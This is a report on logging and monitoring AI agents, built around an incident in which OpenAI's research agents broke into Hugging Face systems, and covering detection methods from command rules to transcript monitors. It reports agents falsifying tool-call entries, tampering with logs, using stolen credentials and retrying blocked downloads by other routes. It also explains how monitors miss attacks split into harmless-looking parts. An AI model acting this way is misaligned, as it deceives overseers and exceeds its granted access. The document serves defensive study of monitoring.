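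OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself had supplied. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had run a scorer of the kind the agents feared, it would have read transcripts like theirs.

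Both accounts could still be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different copy of the record, or OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to change an entry after the system had saved it, which agrees with what Wijk and colleagues found. OpenAI probably knew about the falsified calls, since it commented on drafts written after Wijk and colleagues had discovered them. Neither document specifies which copy the monitors read. A monitor that reads the same transcripts would have received some false information, so OpenAI should say which copy its monitors read.

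Subtler cases may also have escaped notice. The automated search that found the 96 transcripts missed at least one other that Wijk and colleagues knew about, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified calls. Wijk and colleagues argue that there is a large gap between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to see attempts in between. That seems reasonable for the period up to 13 July, but it does not apply to the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, because the investigation did not cover those events.

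The message board and what Hugging Face found in its own systems also support the general account of the intrusion, so the known cases do not undermine it. These cases matter more to someone using a single transcript to check whether a particular command ran.

### Records beyond the agent's reach

Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own working environments. This did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism. The agents usually realised this, and one concluded that the log it could reach was "Not source of truth."

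A record outside the agent's reach is stronger evidence because the agent would have to break into another system to change it, and might leave traces. But separate storage only protects an entry from later changes. If the information was false when it arrived, the system will store it unchanged, as it did with the falsified tool calls.

To catch a false entry, an investigator needs a record from a system that observed the event independently. If the transcript shows the agent uploading the failed build's output to the team's account, the storage provider's log should show an archive of about the right size arriving at about the right time. To fake the upload, an agent would have to control the provider's log as well as its own transcript.

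By this standard, some of the main evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion is weaker than it looks. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control over the machines that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, because the attempts they saw failed and the agents had little reason to try, but they can't rule it out. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted by Schneier on Security, is based on the agents' logs from an outside code sandbox they were using. Hugging Face was lucky to obtain these logs, but the intruders may have been able to alter them.

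The match between the two companies' evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Separate investigations would be very unlikely to find the same details if their records were badly wrong.

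### What to keep for an investigation

In August 2025, almost a year before the intrusion, Ezell and colleagues listed what companies should keep so that investigators can find the cause of an incident. The list includes much more than commands, and each of its main items would help explain the upload in the build example.

| Information | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the user and the developer | Whether anyone asked for the upload |
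| Outside text that the agent read | Whether the configuration file contained planted instructions |
| Reasoning, responses and actions | Whether the agent misunderstood the task |
| Records from the surrounding software | Whether a filter failed to catch a problem |
| Times and identifiers for the user, session and model | Which run made the upload, and in what order things happened |
| How the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before and after | Whose credential the agent used, and what the storage folder then contained |

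They also want companies to keep a log of changes to each model and its software, and in serious cases to let investigators re-run the same version. Wijk and colleagues could not re-run the research model behind most of the intrusion, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI's transcripts met much of the rest of the list, since they included reasoning and tool results. However, they did not adequately record the times of individual actions, and the Artifactory records did not include adequate identifiers.

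Ezell and colleagues do not expect companies to publish all this. An incident report could contain redacted extracts from the complete logs. Public databases of AI incidents have been built from much less, because they depend on news articles and voluntary submissions. For example, the public notices about the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot describe what happened, but not why the assistant followed the hidden instructions or how they got past its filters.

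### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change both periods.

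None of these duties applies yet. Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

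These rules may do little for the build example even once they apply, since an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. *Article 12* also specifies the log's purpose in more detail than its contents. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of use, the database consulted, the data that produced a match and the people who checked the result. It doesn't mention commands or reasoning traces, or require anyone to store the log where the AI system can't change it.

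### The cost of detailed records

A full transcript of the build repair might include customer records that the agent opened by accident, or a working password that a command printed. Keeping such material creates a privacy risk even if nobody misuses it. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping complete logs for a limited initial period and extending that period when an investigation requires it. They would keep logs longer when an incident is more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

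They cite the example of Anthropic, whose policy at the time was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored no data by default. Such an agreement protects the customer's secrets but may make a thorough investigation impossible.

The Hugging Face case shows how much the retention period can matter. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, 69 days after an agent left the first note on Artifactory. If OpenAI had deleted its research transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the record of how the message board began. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been more than long enough to preserve that record.

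Detailed records can also be useful to attackers. The agents searched for Hugging Face credentials partly to see records of other ExploitGym runs. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Stored transcripts could allow the same thing if they contain working credentials and other agents can read them.

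Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Wijk and colleagues' private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase some of the others.

Removing credentials before storing a record can reduce the danger, but investigators may need to match credentials, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. To allow this, a company can replace each credential with a code that is always the same for that credential but can't be used to log in.

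## Judging one command at a time

The simplest monitor judges one log entry at a time, such as the upload in the build example, and can do so before the command runs. Some monitors apply rules, which are patterns that security staff have linked to earlier attacks. Others compare the command with a baseline, a statistical picture of what the same user or machine normally does. The newest use an AI model to read the command and some of the surrounding text.

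| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail on the four commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The program, its arguments (the files, settings and addresses given to it) and often the program that started it | Match or no match | Treats the repair and the theft alike |
| Baseline | The command and a history of earlier ones | A score for how unusual it is | Gives the theft a low score if repairs often include the same steps |
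| AI model | The command, plus whatever instructions and earlier steps the monitor supplies | A judgement, sometimes with a reason | Takes "fix the build" as permission for the upload |

### Fixed rules

A company could stop the theft with a rule that blocks uploads to public storage services, but the rule would also stop an honest agent from sending the failed build's output to the engineer. Exempting approved services would allow the honest upload but also the theft, because the outsider's account is on an approved service. A rule that allows only the team's own account would block the theft and allow the honest upload, as long as the logged command includes the account and somebody keeps the list of allowed accounts up to date. No such rule helps with the first two commands, because reading the configuration file and listing the folder look the same in both cases.

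A small change to a command can also let it evade a rule. *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) compares a commercial detection system with a language model that scores commands. The commercial system detected one kind of disguised command when wrapped in Java, but missed a Python version that the language model scored as highly suspicious.

Agents cause the opposite problem as well, because their harmless work matches rules meant for attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which of the security company's rules AI agents set off on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Blocking rules stop an action, while silent rules only record it. Sophos counted the number of different machines affected and gave each category's share:

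| Category | What the rules look for | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Programs reading saved passwords or login data | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | Code started in ways that attackers favour | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Activity that looks disguised | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Contact with outside machines that resembles an attacker's channel | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

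One rule, which stops programs from decrypting login data saved by a web browser, accounted for 42.6% of the hits in the credential category. Sophos traced some of these hits to GStack, an add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code control a browser. Sophos considers this use almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. It used a program built into Windows that attackers also use for downloads, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations and then, about ten minutes after the first attempt, switched to a different built-in program, which a different rule blocked. Security analysts used to treat this sort of persistence as a sign of a live intruder rather than a simple script, but according to Sophos, harmless agents now do it routinely.

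Some hits remain unexplained. For example, the coding tool Cursor tried to put a script in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, a common way for intruders to keep access. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm its purpose.

These figures indicate which kinds of rules agents tend to set off, but not how often. Sophos does not report how many machines were running agents or how many commands the agents issued, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the data. It also does not report fully investigating every hit, and a few of the blocked actions may have been harmful. Sophos also sells the rules it concludes are working as designed. It describes the data as a first pass and says the change in what counts as normal is "not large yet". The individual cases are more informative than the percentages,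 since they show agents doing, for ordinary reasons, the same things attackers do.

A company could stop these alarms by exempting everything an approved agent starts, but that would also exempt an agent that had overstepped its task or followed planted instructions. Elastic, another security vendor, advises against this. It recommends relaxing rules about noisy routine steps, such as repeated package installations on a build machine. Rules about a few outcomes, such as collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination, would stay active whoever causes them. This seems sensible, but it would miss the theft in the build example if the rule treated the approved service as a usual destination.

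Elastic also lists its product rules that correspond to each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. Several detect events that are abnormal in themselves, such as a data-processing server opening a command line. Elastic argues that rules about single outcomes are harder to evade than rules that match a particular sequence of steps, because an intruder can change the order of the steps more easily than the result.

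Elastic made the claims in this list after Hugging Face and OpenAI had explained the attack. It did not run the rules on Hugging Face's records, and it says it does not claim that they cover everything the agents tried. To demonstrate a related product that uses AI to group alerts, Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data based on public reports. A rule for a type of behaviour might not have matched the agents' actual commands, and even if it had, nobody might have picked out the alert among the others that day. To test this, Elastic would need to finalize its rules in advance and run them on the recorded attack mixed with ordinary activity from the same servers.

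### Detecting another person at the keyboard

A baseline can catch an attack nobody has seen before, because it needs only a record of normal work. Researchers have studied this approach for decades through masquerade detection, which means detecting when someone is using another person's account.

For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people often control by typing commands. To protect privacy, they kept only the name of each command, not its arguments. If a user typed "more myfile" to read a file, the data would show only "more".

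The researchers used 50 users as targets and the other 20 as masqueraders. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as a clean history. The researchers divided the rest into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the masqueraders at random. A masquerade had a 1% chance of starting at any clean block and an 80% chance of continuing from each block into the next. This produced 40 masquerades, and 21 of the 50 targets had none. The analysts did not know where the masquerades were.

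All six methods in the experiment scored whole blocks of commands, because a single command name is weak evidence of who typed it. The simplest method, uniqueness, looks for commands that are new to the user and rare among everyone else. It gives each command a rarity value of 1 minus the fraction of the 50 users who have used it, so a command that everybody has used gets 0 and one that nobody has used gets 1. The method adds this value if the command is new to the user, subtracts a weighted version of it if the command is familiar, and averages the results over the block. A score above 0.2319 raised an alarm. For example, a block with 24 commands that nobody had used before and 76 that everybody had used would score 0.24, just enough for an alarm.

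If everyone at a company reads files, lists folders, compresses directories and uploads archives, the four commands in the build example add nothing to this score, so a thief could run them repeatedly without raising an alarm.

| Method | What makes a block suspicious | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the user and rare among others | 39.4% | 1.4% |
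| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual pairs of consecutive commands | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer patterns, or unusual frequencies if many commands are rare | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly when added to the user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match | Little similarity to the user's earlier runs of ten commands | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the one before | 41.1% | 2.7% |

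Schonlau and colleagues asked the developers of the first four methods to aim for a false positive rate of 1%, but none of the methods achieved it. When the researchers later adjusted the alarm thresholds to compare the methods fairly, the best ones missed about 70% of the masquerade blocks at that rate and about 30% at a false positive rate of 5%.

Detection was also slow. With false positives held at 1%, the methods caught 15 to 30% of the masquerades after one block of 100 commands. After about ten blocks, most methods had caught 40 to 50%. A theft that takes four commands would be finished long before then.

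The experiment was deliberately difficult because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing their own work, and a real intruder might do something stranger. An alarm meant that someone other than the account's owner was probably typing, whereas a defender wants to know whether that person is doing harm. A colleague who had borrowed the account to print a document would have set off the alarm as readily as an intruder.

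### How much detail to log

Later researchers nearly doubled the uniqueness method's detection rate using only the same command names. In *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, Maxion and Townsend used naive Bayes, a common text-classification method that considers how often each user types each command and ignores the order. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, reports that this raised the detection rate to 61.5%, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. A later variation, which could revise its scores for earlier blocks, reached 75% with the same false positive rate.

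Maxion (2003) then tested whether the missing detail limited these methods. The data in *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines* included arguments, option settings, the symbols that join commands and the shortcuts that users defined. In the build example, a log of command names alone would contain "compress" and "upload" for both the repair and the theft. An enriched log could also show which directory the agent compressed and where it sent the archive.

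Salsbury (2010), in *Masquerade detection using fortified naive Bayes*, reports that some masqueraders always escaped detection, even with enriched command lines, and attributes this to commands that had not appeared before. A method that learns from frequencies has no data on a new command, so it has to rely on an assumption about how suspicious new commands are.

Arguments matter especially for catching human intruders who live off the land, the problem described in the guidance from CISA and its partners, because the names of the programs they run reveal very little. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a system for sorting security alerts, compares full command lines on the reasoning that an intruder has to give a legitimate program unusual arguments to make it do something unusual. This should work well when an intruder misuses a program. It works less well in the build example, where the thief wants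 the compression program to do its normal job on a different directory.

Treating every difference in the arguments as a warning can also cause many false alarms. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a simple detector that flagged any program whose name and location did not appear in a record of normal activity. When the detector compared exact command lines instead, it generally caught more malicious activity but also flagged far more harmless activity. The false positive rate rose to 9.2% on one dataset and nearly 28% on another. On a third, the detector flagged more than seven times as many processes as before, and its precision fell. On a fourth, the results did not change because the command lines added no new information.

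An exact command line can change with every new file name, date or temporary folder, even when the work is the same. Sophos' *Anomaly detection betrayed us, so we gave it a new job* (2025) describes a system that processed about 50 million different command lines a day. Presenting this work at the Black Hat security conference, Sophos acknowledged that flagging unusual commands often produces so many false positives that the method becomes expensive and inefficient. It therefore used the unusual commands that turned out to be harmless to improve a separate classifier, instead of relying on unusualness alone to identify attacks.

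A log should therefore include arguments, but a monitor should check what they refer to rather than whether it has seen the exact text before. For example, it could check whether the directory belongs to the build or whether the receiving account belongs to the company.

### When the agent uses its own account

Masquerade detection depends on the intruder behaving differently from the account's owner. Ben Salem and colleagues contrast masqueraders with traitors, who misuse access an organisation has given them. They compare a masquerader to a credit card thief, who has the card but doesn't know what its owner usually buys. A traitor already knows the system and may keep behaving normally while doing harm, so a profile of past behaviour is much less useful.

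An agent can resemble either a masquerader or a traitor. OpenAI's agents were masquerading when they used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and a sudden change in what one of those users did could have been a useful clue. The agent in the build example is closer to a traitor, because it uses its own account and the tools its job requires, and its history probably includes many legitimate repairs with the same four commands. This is true even if the agent intends no harm and is following instructions that an outsider planted.

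An agent's normal behaviour may also be hard to define, because an engineer can ask the same agent to repair a build in the morning and reorganise a database in the afternoon. A baseline broad enough to include both tasks would miss a good deal of harmful activity, while a narrow one would flag each new assignment.

Baselines have to change as people's work changes, so undetected misuse can become part of the record of normal behaviour. Schonlau and colleagues tried to prevent this. The uniqueness method, for example, added new commands to a user's history only if they scored well below the alarm threshold. By July, agents' messages and other unusual activity so dominated Artifactory's records that a baseline learned from them might have treated the misuse as normal and a routine package download as unusual.

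### Models that review tool calls

An AI model can judge a command by its likely purpose, without an exact match to an earlier one. The language model in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* could recognise variations in a command's settings and arguments that the commercial system missed. When it scored one line at a time, it mostly caught commands that would give an outsider remote control of a machine, which are suspicious on their own. A version that processed several lines together could also detect harmful combinations of commands.

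The reviewers in current coding agents are general-purpose models and can take the user's request into account. If the engineer asked only for a corrected version number, a reviewer could see that uploading an archive had nothing to do with the task. Neither a fixed rule nor a baseline of past commands would normally include the request. The reviewer might still not know what was in the archive or who owned the receiving account, unless the software looked up and supplied those details.

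Anthropic's published error rates for its two-stage check in Claude Code are per action. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the check would flag about one in 250 harmless calls of the kind tested, which is tolerable if the agent can find another way to do its work. The check also missed 17% of real overeager actions, which is more serious. Repeated checks may not help much, because a reviewer that has misread the user's request as permission for one upload will probably make the same mistake about the next.

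Codex's auto-review can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it, but OpenAI did not use it in the July tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later tested it on a set of recorded runs from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

This is better evidence than Elastic's list, because OpenAI applied its reviewer to what the agents had done. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged or the number of harmless actions flagged. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything could have achieved the same result. OpenAI also chose runs it already knew were involved in the intrusion, so the experiment can't show how well the reviewer would pick out dangerous actions during ordinary work.

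A replay also can't show what the agents would have done if the reviewer had stopped them. Blocking one early action might have prevented everything that followed in that run. Or the agent might have looked for another route, as Codex did when it couldn't download Python, and as the agents in the July tests did after OpenAI closed their first way to the internet. Because the agents shared what they found, a credential obtained through one missed action could also have helped all the other agents.

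The recorded runs also differed from ordinary use of Codex. OpenAI found in separate preliminary experiments that the software and standing instructions it supplies with Codex could reduce the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of its previous level. A reviewer in ordinary use might therefore see far fewer dangerous actions than the replay contained, and those might be of a different kind.

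Auto-review might also have missed the start of the incident. The agents that left the first notes on Artifactory did not have to break in, so a reviewer that examines only calls needing elevated permissions might never have received those calls.

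## Connecting steps that look harmless on their own

A monitor can treat each command as weak evidence and combine it with the evidence from the others. If it checks each command separately, it doesn't use what the earlier ones revealed.

### How weak clues add up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply to odds, here the ratio of malicious runs to harmless ones. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence in a malicious run divided by its probability in a harmless one.

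Suppose that 1 run in 100,000 is malicious, and that each of the four commands is three times as likely to appear in a malicious run as in a benign one.

| Evidence so far | Increase in the odds | Malicious runs among those that match |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Read a configuration file | 3-fold | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Also listed a storage folder | 9-fold | About 1 in 11,000 |
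| Also compressed a directory | 27-fold | About 1 in 3,700 |
| Also uploaded the archive | 81-fold | About 1 in 1,200 |

Even after an 81-fold increase, more than 99.9% of the runs with all four commands would still be harmless. It would take eleven clues, each as strong as one of these commands, to make a malicious run more likely than a harmless one.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the steps are independent within each group of runs. In practice, even a harmless run is more likely to upload something if it has compressed a directory, because the usual reason to compress a directory is to send it somewhere. If every run that compressed a directory went on to upload it, the upload would add no information. The odds would rise only 27-fold, and a monitor that multiplied by three again would count the same evidence twice.

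Related steps together can also be stronger evidence than the multiplication suggests. Suppose that half of malicious runs, but only 1 harmless run in 10,000, compress a directory the agent has just discovered and send the archive to an account the company doesn't own. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, which raises the odds to about 1 in 20. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a monitor should look for connections between commands as well as count suspicious ones. Here, it would need to know that the archive sent outside the company came from the newly discovered directory.

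### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records such links in a diagram of a computer's processes, files and network connections, with arrows showing how data or control passed between them. In the build example, arrows would lead from the customer records to the compression program, then to the archive, the upload program and the outside connection. This path would remain even if the agent waited three days before the upload or ran a thousand unrelated commands in between.

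*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) presents a detection system that builds graphs of this kind from the operating system's records. The system looks for events that match known attacker behaviour, drawing on MITRE's catalogue. Many of its patterns also require a connection to an earlier stage of an attack. For example, it treats a newly opened command line as a sign of an intruder only if the process that opened it is closely linked to a suspected break-in.

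HOLMES then scores the connected events. It gives each of seven attack stages a value for severity, such as 6 for moderate, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if no events match the stage. It raises each value to a power between 1.1 and 1.7, with higher powers for later stages, and multiplies the results. In one test, an attacker got in through a malicious website, explored the machine and sent out information. HOLMES matched five stages, with values of 10, 6, 8, 8 and 6, and gave the attack a score of 1,163,881. The highest score for harmless activity on that machine was 61.

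Multiplication lets several moderate signs combine into a strong one, as in Bayes' rule. But the researchers chose the values and weights by judgement, so the score can rank sequences of events but isn't the probability of an attack.

The test data came from an exercise run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which a professional red team attacked machines that were also doing ordinary work. The first dataset contained 20 days of logs and nine attacks on seven machines. Attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The lowest-scoring attack got 608 and the highest-scoring harmless activity got 338, so a threshold between them would have separated the two groups perfectly.

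That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Milajerdi and colleagues chose the threshold using the same scores. Their two-week live test was stricter, since they fixed the settings beforehand and did not know when or how the red team would attack. They report no missed attacks, but HOLMES raised an unstated number of false alarms when administrators logged in from unfamiliar addresses. A further two weeks with only harmless activity produced no false alarms. At the live threshold of 1,378, however, HOLMES would have missed a repeat of the attack that scored 608, though that attack was incomplete and did no harm.

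HOLMES also makes an investigator's job easier. In one case, it reduced 10 million records to a diagram with 16 points.

Applying this design to agents raises two difficulties. HOLMES assumes that an attack starts outside the organisation, but the agent in the build example already has access, so patterns that depend on an earlier break-in might never match. The graph also follows data between programs but not within them. If an agent reads hundreds of files through a single program, the graph would connect all those files to everything the program did next. HOLMES discards weak connections, but it could not determine which file had led the agent to upload the archive.

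### Newer systems on company machines

Many later systems learn a baseline from provenance graphs and flag whatever differs from it. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on data from users of two security services at a large technology company. All five had performed well in their developers' own tests. Researchers most often run such tests on the DARPA data.

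The results were much worse on two real attacks, a mining attack and an information theft. Xiao and colleagues measured how often a system would rank a randomly chosen malicious item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. The five systems averaged 61% on the mining attack and 57% on the theft. The best result for each attack was above 92%, but the worst was below 50%. When harmless activity on a machine kept changing, three of the systems had false positive rates above 23%, even with no attack under way.

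This is likely because the DARPA machines were unusually predictable. In one DARPA dataset, more than 96% of processes had fewer than a fifth of their events classed as unfamiliar. On a real machine, only about 65% did, and in about a fifth of processes every event was unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues developed a method that reduced the false positive rate from about 25% to 10%, which would still produce many false alarms on a busy machine.

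In one of their controlled tests, Kairos flagged 42 of 44 malicious items and 2,821 of about 23,600 harmless ones. Orthrus flagged just one malicious item and only about three harmless ones. Yet Orthrus had the best ranking score of the five systems, so its main problem was where it set its alarm threshold.

An alert also has limited use if it doesn't help an investigator follow the attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* reports that several systems detected attacks but didn't identify enough of the processes involved. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of research in this field, notes that ranking saved records differs from raising alerts as events arrive. This is a good reason to give the live test of HOLMES more weight than its perfect separation of the earlier data.

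### Reading an agent's transcript

A monitor that reads transcripts has less to reconstruct because the actions are already in order. It can read the whole run at once, split it into separate windows, or work through it while keeping a running summary.

| Method | What it can connect in the build example | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | All four commands and the engineer's request | Small details in a very long record |
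| Separate windows | Commands that fall within the same window | Any connection that spans a longer distance |
| Running summary | The upload and whatever the summary kept from earlier steps | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |

Suppose each window covers 100 steps, and the agent lists the storage folder at step 20 and uploads the archive at step 340. No window would contain both commands. A running summary could connect them, but only if the monitor kept the folder's name for 320 steps before it mattered. A summary can also preserve mistakes. If the monitor wrongly notes that the engineer approved uploads, it may rely on that note for the rest of the run.

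Reading the whole run avoids these problems, but an AI model can miss things in a long text. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged harmful requests more often as a conversation grew to about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Beyond that point, more text did not help. Reading the whole run also takes a lot of computation if the monitor has to start again after every new action.

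Another approach is to have one model read the whole transcript and pick out the important steps for a second model to judge. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this method in *Back to Basics* by adding hints to the transcript. Some hints were provenance links, such as between a step that wrote a file and a later step that ran it. Others came from security scanners. A third kind compared the agent's actions with a list of permitted operations that a separate model had drawn up from the user's task. In the build example, these hints could show that the uploaded archive contained customer records and that the engineer had not asked for any upload.

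The test used 1,037 runs in which an agent pursued a hidden malicious goal during system administration work, and 620 harmless runs. Ben-Levi and colleagues chose attacks that other researchers had revised to make them hard to detect, and the transcripts contained no reasoning. They tried the hints with six inexpensive monitors, each with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. The hints raised detection rates for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 for somewhat stronger ones. One of the better monitors, based on Qwen3.6-Flash, detected 51.8% of the attacks.

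In most of its remaining failures, that monitor had found the attack but misjudged it. In runs where the researchers knew which step was malicious, its first model selected that step 96.9% of the time with hints and 93.6% without them. The second model therefore usually had the evidence but still let about half of the attacks through. Often, a monitor described the harmful action and then accepted an innocent explanation for it or scored it too low. The hints corrected 305 of 1,200 sampled failures across all six monitors, or about a quarter.

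It isn't clear how much the provenance links contributed. In a smaller test with 200 malicious and 200 harmless runs, Ben-Levi and colleagues removed the provenance graph but kept the other hints. One monitor's detection rate fell from 51% to 44%, but two others improved, from 18% to 28% and from 43% to 51%. These differences could be partly due to chance. The hints as a whole helped, though they added 16 to 19% more input text, and an attacker who knew the rules for generating them might be able to avoid them.

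### Harmful tasks divided into harmless parts

Monitoring is harder when the user, rather than the agent, is hiding the purpose. GTG-1002's operators did this by giving Claude small technical jobs that seemed legitimate. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the problem by creating 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and tampering with audit records, that involved ordinary business software. They then used a model to split each task into parts, six on average.

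They first checked whether each part looked harmless on its own. Three models designed to recognise dangerous requests classified each part separately and labelled about 97% of them benign. People who reviewed a sample of 150 parts agreed with these labels at least 94% of the time.

Next, the researchers gave the tasks to seven agents, clearing the conversation after each part. Six of the agents refused 88 to 96% of the complete tasks but only 6 to 17% of the divided ones, even though refusing any single part counted as refusing the whole task. The seventh agent refused 24% of the complete tasks and 2% of the divided ones. The six more cautious agents fully accomplished at most 3% of the complete tasks, compared with 43 to 68% of the divided ones. When a divided attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake in carrying it out.

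These results measure what agents refuse, not how well a monitor detects an attack. Kothamasu and colleagues designed every task to have harmless parts, so the 97% figure does not show how often a real attack could be divided this way. They also did not test ordinary tasks divided in the same way. A monitor that flagged every sequence of six business requests would catch all these attacks, but it would also flag too much ordinary office work to be useful.

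An attack split into harmless-looking steps is much easier to detect when all the steps are in a single conversation. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied such attacks in 2025, and Brown and colleagues built a version for agents working on hacking exercises. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially all of these attacks when the steps were in one conversation. The same monitor caught about 20% when the researchers spread the steps over separate accounts.

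### Joining records from different accounts and agents

A monitor can recognise a sequence spread over several records only if it examines those records together. If 1,000 agents carry out each of the four steps from the build example in a day, there are a trillion ways to choose one agent for each step. Almost all of these combinations are meaningless, and some will look suspicious by coincidence. A monitor therefore needs a reason to connect particular records, such as a file that one agent wrote and another read.

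Connecting records by account name can group unrelated work done under a shared login and miss related work that an attacker spreads across several accounts. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had a better link because the agents' transcripts mentioned the location of their message board, but the investigators knew to look for it only after the attack. A live monitor has to find connections that nobody has identified in advance.

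*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of checking for attacks spread over separate sessions, about 24 per attack on average. One method judged each session alone. Another joined the users' messages from all the sessions and read them in order. The third kept up to 50 of the most significant fragments and judged those together. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

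The test had two sets of 26 attacks. In the easier set, at least one session usually revealed the attack. For the harder set, Azarafrooz revised those sessions so that most would seem harmless when read alone. Both sets used the same 28 harmless cases, 14 of them ordinary and 14 resembling attacks.

| Method | Easier attacks detected | Harder attacks detected | False alarms on ordinary cases | False alarms on cases resembling attacks |
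|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages joined | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first method declined partly because Azarafrooz used its judgements to decide which sessions to revise. More surprisingly, the method that joined the messages missed half of the harder attacks, even though it had all the users' messages and they fitted comfortably within the model's limit. Selecting fragments worked better and produced fewer false alarms, presumably because the model had less irrelevant text to process.

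But the test was small, and the advantage on the harder set amounts to six attacks. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, tested only one family of models and presents the results as a first look at the problem. The figures for the selected fragments measure whether the method recognised an attack, not whether it did so in time to stop it. The one attack it missed in the easier set involved several agents colluding, and the evidence was in how they coordinated rather than in any user's messages.

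Brown and colleagues studied a larger stream of requests from many accounts. Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning. If a request is suspicious enough, or if a group collects enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together. Most requests never reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

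The researchers hid 50 divided hacking exercises among harmless conversations and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. They compared their monitor with one that read each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations for each malicious one | Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.4 to 3.1% |
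| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. This may be why the standard monitor did much better here than in the earlier test, where it caught about 20%. A company that blocked one request might still have allowed most of the attack, although the monitor that worked across accounts also flagged attacks up to 31% sooner.

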